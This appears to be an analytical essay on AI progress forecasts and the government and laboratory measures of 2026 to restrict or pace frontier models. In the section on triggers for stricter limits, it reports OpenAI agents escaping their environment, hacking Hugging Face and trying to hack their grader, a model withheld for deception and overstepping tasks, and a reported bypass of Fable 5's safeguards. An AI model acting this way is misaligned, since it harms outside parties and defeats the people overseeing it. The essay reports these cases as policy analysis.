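The AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects rapid AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that a *superhuman AI researcher* would probably arrive in 2027. They use the term for AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. The 2027 forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so it does not account for possible restrictions.

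Their main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this below 4%. The forecast has changed a lot within a year. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's median date for automating software engineering from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed their dates only slightly, and the much larger revision followed in November.

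Several of the methods behind the November forecast extend a recent trend and give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Extending a trend assumes that no stall interrupts it, so these methods can't be used to estimate how likely a stall is. The 35–65% chance that TED-AI does not arrive before 2028 isn't the chance of a stall either, because TED-AI could take another year or two even if progress remained very fast.

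The Swift Centre's forecasts partly fill the gap that Lifland and colleagues leave on deliberate slowdowns. Oscar combined the two sets of forecasts and estimated that pacing would make the median date for TED-AI seven to nine months later, assuming that pacing is equally likely whether progress is fast or slow. The Swift forecasters' estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would become a two-year one ranged from 17% to 80%. Given the pooled 19% chance of a one-year delay, this range implies a 3% to 15% chance of a two-year delay.

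Together with the appliedAI Institute's figure, this suggests that a deliberate delay is more likely than a technical plateau in the next few years. The comparison is loose because a one-year delay is much milder than several years without progress.

People can be sceptical about AI's effects without expecting a stall. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will set the pace of social change. AI might find promising drugs much faster, for example, while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to reduce such delays by reforming how regulators test drugs, and don't see them as a permanent protection against change.

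They also see a growing gap between work that a computer can check and open-ended work, though they give no probability of a stall. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents produced. If this view is right, a plan that depends on AI quickly transforming hospitals or schools could fail even though the models keep improving.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

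Forecasts that gave a date for a stall have done badly so far. The plateau that the Centre for Future Generations described for late 2026 did not happen, and neither did the levelling-off that Ge and colleagues projected from July. Todd (2026) compares 18 months of predictions with events in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and finds that forecasts of continued progress were usually too cautious as well. The table adds two forecasts of progress that were too fast: one from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, and a possibility that Greenblatt (2025) had taken seriously, described in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

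| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Median expert: 75% on the FrontierMath test by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Median AI researcher in December 2024: AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Superforecasters: combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic reaches $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
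| *AI 2027*: the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion, at Anthropic |
| Forecasters: close to 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, in 2025 | About 80% |
| Greenblatt: time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025 | A little over two hours |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that what they predicted would happen in six months usually took between six and 18 months. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions from an earlier contest, held in 2022 with 169 participants, and found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate overall. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports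 that both groups have underestimated AI's scores on three well-known benchmarks.

Even *AI 2027*, a very aggressive scenario, held up fairly well. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario.

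Nearly all of these predictions cover the same period, in which progress sped up, so everyone who expected a return to the older trend was wrong at the same time. Todd's early forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. The same caution would have looked wise in a period that contained a stall, so these errors don't show that cautious forecasts are always wrong. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

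Someone who predicts a stall every year may be wrong many times before being right. Laplace's rule of succession is a crude way to estimate the chance of something that has not yet happened. After *n* years without the event, the chance that it happens within the next *k* years is

*k* / (*n* + *k* + 1).

Time horizons have grown steadily for about six years, so the rule gives a 30% chance that a stall begins in the next three. This is probably too high, because the rule ignores all the evidence about current models and investment. But six years of growth alone cannot justify an estimate as low as 5%. An estimate that low would have to be based on how fast AI is improving now and how much computing capacity companies have already ordered. On this evidence, a 5–15% chance that a technical plateau begins before the end of 2029 seems reasonable, and a slowdown seems considerably more likely.

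### What should change the estimate

The most convincing sign of a plateau would be a year in which several leading laboratories used much more compute and new methods, yet made no gains on tests that still had room for improvement. Suppose the chance that a plateau has begun is 10% beforehand. If such a year is 60% likely during a plateau and 5% likely otherwise, the chance rises to 57%:

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.57

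One disappointing model from one company should matter far less. If such a model is 80% likely during a plateau and 40% likely otherwise, the same calculation gives an 18% probability of a plateau. Even a long run of disappointing results at one laboratory can be misleading, as happened with OpenAI's pretraining.

The forecast from Lifland and colleagues can soon be tested. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher and AI's contribution to research has stopped growing, a slowdown will look more likely, but a plateau only slightly more so, because progress could continue at its present speed. If AI's contribution rises well above 1.7 times, a stall in the following year or two would look less likely, unless governments or companies impose one.

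Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests of open-ended research with newer models. If reviewers still reject the models' papers after several generations, that would be evidence of a lasting limit on AI's ability to do this kind of work, even if AI kept improving at software and mathematics.

Ordinary economic growth would be very weak evidence about whether AI has stalled. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' uncertainty about growth in 2025–2029, the middle 80% of outcomes ran from 0.7% to 4.6% a year with no scenario assumed, and from 1.2% to 6.4% assuming rapid AI progress. Growth of 2.5% a year would be unsurprising in either case.

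## How governments can restrict frontier systems

Governments can deliberately delay AI progress by restricting chips, the training of a model, a laboratory's private use of it, its release, or who may use it. Limits on chips can slow progress for years, whereas limits on users may not slow the laboratories' work. The United States used both kinds of limit in 2026. In June it made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models, and in November it tightened control over chips that Chinese companies use remotely.

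### Where a restriction can take effect

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers rules that would require developers to get approval before training a model, publishing its weights (the trained parameters), or offering it through an *API*, which lets other software send it requests. American regulators already approve aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors in a similar way. The table adds chips, which developers need for training, and internal use, which comes between training and release.

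| Point of restriction | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | New computing capacity for the companies or countries concerned | Chips already installed, work on better methods, and every existing model |
| Training runs | New models above the permitted size or ability | Research on methods, smaller models, and use of existing models |
| Internal use | A laboratory's use of its newest model for its own work, including AI research | Research by people and by older models |
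| Public release | Sales to the public, or publication of the weights | Training, internal use, and private access for selected partners |
| Access by particular users | Use by a named group, such as foreign nationals | Use by everyone else, if the company can tell users apart |

A laboratory that cannot sell its best model can still use it internally to build the next one. Claude, for example, already writes most of Anthropic's new code. For a few months, a ban on release might even speed up research by freeing chips that had been serving customers. Over a longer period, the company would lose the revenue that pays for more chips.

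Governments that want to limit the release of an open-weight model have to act before its weights are published. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating these models.

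Better methods are even harder to restrict. Mark and Scher discuss classifying dangerous AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear research. American courts would presume such secrecy unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Without such secrecy, better methods would keep improving models even under a strict limit on the size of training runs.

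### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners to use in defending computer systems. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department and withdrew both versions within hours.

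Commerce had sent an *"is informed" letter*, which it uses to tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. This one covered every foreign national in the world, including those who worked for Anthropic. The licence requirement applied even to foreigners inside the United States, unless they were lawful permanent residents, because American rules treat releasing controlled technology to them as a *deemed export* to their home country.

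Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the order, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including American customers, whom the order did not cover.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that this was the aim all along. The explanation is plausible because the article cites Axios reporting that officials had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, and that one wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. If it is right, a company that learned to check its users' nationality might still lose its American customers the next time.

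The government said it was concerned that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, had reported a way to bypass some of these safeguards. According to David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

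Anthropic disputed how serious the weakness was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem and that other public models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic warned that applying this standard to every company would essentially halt new releases by all frontier developers. It did accept that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), also from Anthropic, later reported that several weaker models had reproduced the findings. One was Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that a directive to Anthropic could not restrict.

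Anthropic was judging its own product, but Spencer Fane reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives shared its doubts and signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Still, the government had good reason to care how well Fable 5's safeguards held. Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5 with safeguards added, and Anthropic had kept Mythos 5 from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a given weakness was, and Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun to draft one.

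On 26 June, Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 30 June, it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, but set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

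Fable 5 returned for customers worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 came back only for a group of government-approved American organisations, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The restored Fable 5 was somewhat less useful because its new filter stopped more harmless requests during routine programming and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints that Fable 5 also refused basic biology questions.

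### What customers lost and what they used instead

The clearest public account of a loss comes from Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds AI tools for lawyers and has employees in Canada. It sued the US government on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes its claim of "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. A company seeking an injunction has a strong incentive to describe its losses this way. Fable 5 had also been available for only three days, according to TechSpot, so few firms can have rebuilt their work around it. The case is better evidence of how abruptly access can end than of how much harm customers would suffer from losing a model they had used for a year.

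Customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic kept running, or to a rival such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, another law firm's guide, warned that some companies' software adopted Anthropic's latest model automatically, so those companies first had to find every place where this happened. They might then have to check the substitute against their promises to customers and their industry's rules. How many customers switched suppliers, and for how long, is much less clear.

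CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between Europe and the United States, argues that the shutdown hurt the people who defend computer networks, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. Other suppliers saw a chance to win customers. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged its customers to use open-weight models. These campaigns reflect what sellers thought customers were worried about, but they are only weak evidence that many customers left.

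Most contracts did not provide for a shutdown like this. The law firm Spencer Fane observes that 18 days is longer than the brief outages for which suppliers usually give credits, but shorter than an outage that might let a customer cancel. The firm advises buyers to negotiate for notice, lower fees and help moving to another model, and to require proof that the supplier has a substitute ready. A school or hospital that buys AI through another company would need the same terms from that company, because Commerce and Anthropic settled the matter without consulting customers.

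### The voluntary review and the first release of GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones count as *covered frontier models*. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners.

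The order sets no date for public release, although news reports often describe the arrangement as a review of up to 30 days before public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order also doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners' early access may last. If the developer agreed, a model could stay with the government and a few favoured firms indefinitely.

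The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how government review could miss dangerous models. Major developers could decline to take part, officials could define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days could be too short to find the dangers. The tests also measure only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous in another way might never qualify for review.

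OpenAI went through a version of this process before officials had finished designing it. On 26 June, the company announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request and had told the government who they were. It objected to making this the long-term default, arguing that it would keep the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. The broad release came 13 days later, on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

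### Whether this amounts to licensing

Under a licensing system, a company cannot sell a product until the government approves it. The executive order disclaims any such system for AI models, but the disclaimer applies only to the section on frontier models, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Commerce could therefore use export law against Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order.

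Critics think the government's practice matters more than the text. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. OpenAI agreed to hold back GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government had made an example of Anthropic, and Axios later reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion and complains that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval.

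Officials reportedly completed the framework in early August. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found that it was still secret in mid-October, which left outsiders unsure even which models it covers. (Conner also wrote the article for the Center for American Progress.)

The critics seem right that the review works as a licence for the largest American laboratories. A laboratory that ignored it would break no law, but the Commerce Department could respond with an export letter the same day, so a request is hard to refuse. The review offers companies very little as a licence, though, because they do not know what standard they must meet, and approval does not assure them that the government won't intervene later.

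### The legal argument over remote access

If a laboratory fought such a letter in court, the main question would probably be whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the argument that it does not. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and Mayer Brown cites three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, on which companies have relied. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it.

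The order's scope is another difficulty. One of the two provisions Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia. But Commerce required a licence for every foreign national, so the ban covered a Canadian paralegal at Legion as well as Russian intelligence officers.

Commerce has some reasonable replies. The other provision it cited, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Access to a model can also transfer part of the technology, since a foreign laboratory may imitate the model through distillation. Rozenshtein adds that some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology, if they contain information necessary to develop or use an item that the rules already cover.

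The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds a weakness in the distillation argument. The rules on deemed exports exempt *object code*, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though programmers can reconstruct source code from it with enough effort. It would therefore be strange to control a model because experts can imitate it.

The government's case looks strong for restricting the weights, which ordinary users never receive, but weak for banning all foreign use. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would have to defend such a broad ban as a precaution by showing that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, the point on which the two sides disagreed. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which removed much of the pressure to settle the question.

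The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter dated 18 June that raised questions about this new use of export powers. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

A statute would give restrictions a stronger legal basis. Mark and Scher argue that federal agencies need new authority from Congress before they can require approval for AI models. They expect a requirement backed by that authority to survive a free-speech challenge, partly because the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. They worry more that developers may make a rule obsolete before an agency finishes writing it.

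### European powers and the rule on remote chips

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their access to the European market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

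The Act bases the maximum fine on turnover in the preceding financial year, so the maximum lags behind a fast-growing company's income. Anthropic's annualized revenue was less than $9 billion in November 2025, so a fine in 2026 could not exceed about $270 million. After a full year at the September 2026 rate of about $65 billion, the maximum would be nearly $2 billion.

Exclusion from Europe would probably hurt more than either fine, but it would only limit access. An American laboratory could still train a model and use it at home if the Commission kept it from European customers. How far the Act covers testing inside a laboratory is disputed. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, and the Commission reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over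 agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) notes that some lawyers argue a research exemption puts such tests beyond the Act. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

American chip controls apply much earlier in a model's life. The United States already restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but Chinese laboratories could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that closes part of this gap. Since 19 November, the Commerce Department has required licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The legal basis looks stronger than it was for Fable 5, because a chip is plainly something a company can export.

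Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. This estimate comes from unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), and a company that opposes the rule has an incentive to exaggerate. If the estimate is right and each release brings the same improvement as before, Moonshot would progress half as fast. The slowdown would be smaller if Moonshot used the extra months to improve its methods or kept some access through chips already in China.

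The chip rule could affect users outside China. Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories publish open-weight models, which appeal to firms that want a system the US government cannot switch off. The order against Fable 5 had just made these models more attractive, and the chip rule could weaken them by slowing the laboratories that make them.

### Which measures slow capability

A review before release delays public access to new abilities but does not slow development inside the laboratory. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a 30-day delay leaves the best public model with a time horizon about 17% shorter than it would otherwise be. The gap stays the same if every model is delayed equally.

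A laboratory whose compute is limited falls further behind its competitors over time. Suppose the doubling time for one laboratory's time horizon rises from 3.6 months to 7.2, while its competitors keep their old pace. Its time horizon would be a little under a third of what it would otherwise have been after one year, and a tenth after two.

| Measure | Effect on access | Effect on capability |
|---|---|---|
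| Order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Complete loss of two models for 18 days, then a more restricted Fable 5 | Probably slight, through foreign researchers at Anthropic |
| Staged release of GPT-5.6 | 13 days' delay for most users | Almost none |
| Voluntary review | Up to 30 days before trusted partners; no limit for the public | Little, because internal use continues |
| EU enforcement powers | Possible exclusion from the European market | Indirect, through lost revenue |
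| November rule on remote chips | None at first; later, fewer or weaker Chinese models | Probably a real slowdown at Chinese laboratories |

The order of 12 June came closest to restricting research at an American laboratory. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom were presumably working on the next model, from the company's best models for two weeks. If Commerce had kept that restriction for a year, it might have slowed Anthropic considerably. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights alone would spare ordinary users but still make it hard for American laboratories to employ foreign researchers.

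An access order could also slow capability gains by frightening investors. Anthropic's partners borrow against its future sales, and lenders now know that the government can stop sales of its best model within hours. There is no sign that the 18-day ban did lasting harm, since the company's later share offering was very successful. A ban of several months would test investors' confidence more, especially if the laboratory had few other products to sell.

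None of these measures capped a training run, and METR still found rapid progress in November. The chip rule is the most likely to do more than limit access, but it was only two weeks old at the start of December. If it works as Moonshot fears, we should see longer gaps between Chinese releases during 2027.

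## What could trigger stricter limits, and whether they would hold

The restrictions of 2026 left American laboratories free to train any model they could afford. A legal cap on training, or a ban on laboratories using their newest models in their own research, would go much further. For such a limit to take effect and last, there would first have to be an alarming event, or a measurement that passed a level agreed on beforehand. People would then have to accept that AI was the cause. Politicians would have to want a limit enough to accept its drawbacks, find or pass a law that allows one, and give somebody the means to enforce it. The limit would then have to survive competition from companies and countries that do not observe it.

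The full sequence of six steps is unlikely even if each step is likely. If each had a 70% chance once the previous one had happened, a lasting restriction would have a 12% chance. The Swift Centre forecasters gave a 19% chance of a deliberate delay of a year or more, which implies about 76% per step. But governments sometimes skip steps. In June, the US Commerce Department went from a private report about Fable 5 to an enforced order within days, without a disaster or a new law. Only the last step failed, because the order ended after 18 days.

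### Agents that attacked other systems

In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped the environment they were working in and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier-model development.

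The incident was easy to attribute because the agents were OpenAI's own. It is also directly relevant to training and internal use, because the agents were not part of a product and a ban on releasing models would not have stopped them.

Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, which weakens the incident as a trigger for stricter limits. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, bases the case for slowing down on a projection that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with the same faults might take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He may be right, but legislators would have to act on an extrapolation from a near miss. A similar incident with victims seems the most likely trigger for a limit on development, because the cause and the damage would both be hard to dispute.

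### Cyberattacks and failed safety tests

AI-assisted crime already has victims. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre found that the attackers relied on cheap open models or illicitly resold access, that their methods were not new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. A cap on new training runs would leave those attackers with the same tools, so such attacks are more likely to lead to identity checks, action against resellers or controls on open-weight models.

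A failed safety test can give warning before any harm occurs. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in tests of *alignment* (whether a model does what its developers intend). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) mentions more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited only weeks.

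A failed test may not lead to stricter limits, because the company runs the test and decides how to respond. If the company acts responsibly, there is less pressure for a law. A failed test could lead to a binding restriction if the rules had fixed the consequence in advance, or if a company released a model that had failed and the public found out.

*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) describes how Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while it improved alignment and protected its weights better against theft. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. The November pause did not follow a particular failure, and Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

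### Jobs, public opposition and the November elections

Job losses could affect far more voters than a break-in at Hugging Face. But it is hard to show that AI caused a particular loss, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. A cap on new models would also be a poor remedy, because firms could keep automating work with existing models. Politicians worried about jobs have more direct tools, such as taxes, subsidies and retraining. Still, voters angry about job losses might support a limit that others had proposed on safety grounds.

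In the November elections, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation is now much more likely, partly because campaign groups that favour safety rules did well and the industry's groups did poorly. Any bill will need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

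The administration's position is unclear. Parekh recalls that the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft expressed support for the plan in Amodei's September essay within hours, while NVIDIA's chief executive dissented and the administration called it a hoax. Yet *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and with an accord that advocates placing outside evaluators inside laboratories. There seems to be more political will for inspecting laboratories than for slowing them down.

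Local opposition could also slow AI progress. A county that refuses a permit for a data centre, or a utility that refuses a grid connection, slows the growth of compute even if it has no position on frontier models.

| Trigger | Where it is strong | Where it is weak | Likeliest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents attack outside systems | The cause is clear, and it concerns training and internal use | Little harm so far | Inspection, then limits on internal use |
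| AI-assisted crime | Many victims | Attackers use older and open-weight models | Limits on access |
| Failed safety test | Warns before harm occurs | The company controls the test and the response | One model arrives late |
| Job losses | Many voters care | The cause is disputed, and a cap would not stop automation | Labour and tax policy |
| Measured threshold | Everyone knows the consequence in advance | No victims, and companies may manipulate the score | Whatever the parties agreed |

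The last trigger does not exist yet. Most of the proposals made since July are attempts to create it.

### What the laboratories have proposed

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers included Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The signers did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and they set no threshold that should trigger one.

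Amodei went further in his September essay and called for slower progress now, arguing that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what misaligned agents might do. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. An extra year or two would be useful today, he says, because researchers can study how current models deceive and cheat.

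Under the plan, each laboratory first gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They may need government help to do this, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

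The November essay proposes that a laboratory that has built a significantly more capable model wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. The laboratory could keep training in the meantime with the help of older models, and a qualified government agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei also wants a separate power to block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period, which leaves the new model available for safety and security work.

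In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, while calling it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that laboratories would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. The suggested yardstick is log-perplexity, Pachocki's measure of how well a base model predicts text. According to The Decoder, Altman and Pachocki have also called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary.

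A limit on training compute gradually weakens as methods improve, whereas log-perplexity captures better pretraining methods directly, as changes in prediction error. Mowshowitz quotes a METR researcher who considers log-perplexity a better guide than compute for this reason. But nobody can tell from a log-perplexity of 0.70 how far a model exceeds human ability. The laboratories would have to agree among themselves on how to convert the score into a level of ability, and each would gain from a generous conversion.

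凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports three objections from Kaplan to a limit based on pretraining loss. First, it ignores reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, but Anthropic's internal capability score is 127 for GPT-4o and 142.5 for o1. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so the limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, a company could easily alter its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Third, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

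Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well, ECI scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result carries over to closed models, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because laboratories would concentrate on whatever the cap didn't restrict.

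Kaplan would keep the measure and add three others: a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Together they would be harder to manipulate, but laboratories would have more to argue about when the results conflicted.

### The AI Futures Project's plans

The AI Futures Project, which expects superhuman AI soon, wants much stricter limits. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) sets out four options and argues that the government could impose a version of them with little preparation.

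The simplest limit is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. Companies might, for example, have to use all their compute to serve customers. The ban would last until the government had a scheme that allowed training to resume.

Under the second option, a laboratory would devote at least 70% of its compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. It would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Auditors would then not need to judge whether a project was really about safety, because a company would gain little by developing methods its rivals could see. If a laboratory had been using 60% of its compute for training and experiments, this rule would reduce that amount twelvefold. If its compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the laboratory would need about 2.7 years to regain the amount it had previously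 used for that work.

The third option resembles Amodei's waiting period but might last nine months. The fourth caps estimated risk, for instance at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, and has outside assessors judge whether a company stays within the cap. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best system if a government runs it well, because companies would gain from choosing safer methods even when those were less efficient. They admit it depends on subjective judgments, which an incompetent or malicious government could abuse.

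In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the same group's longer scenario, countries agree to control the pace of AI together before any of them regulates it strictly at home. The group now thinks American rules might have to come first.

| Proposal | Threshold | Who decides | What ends the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| July employee letter | None | Governments, with tools still to be developed | Not specified |
| Amodei: waiting period | A significantly more capable model | A government agency | 60–90 days pass, unless the agency extends them |
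| Amodei: capability thresholds | Ability grows without matching safety and security | The government, through a defined procedure | Safety and security catch up |
| OpenAI: common limits | An agreed log-perplexity, alongside other measures | Laboratories, by agreement | They can understand and monitor AI well enough |
| AI Futures Project: temporary ban | Any improvement to frontier models | The US government | Better rules are ready |
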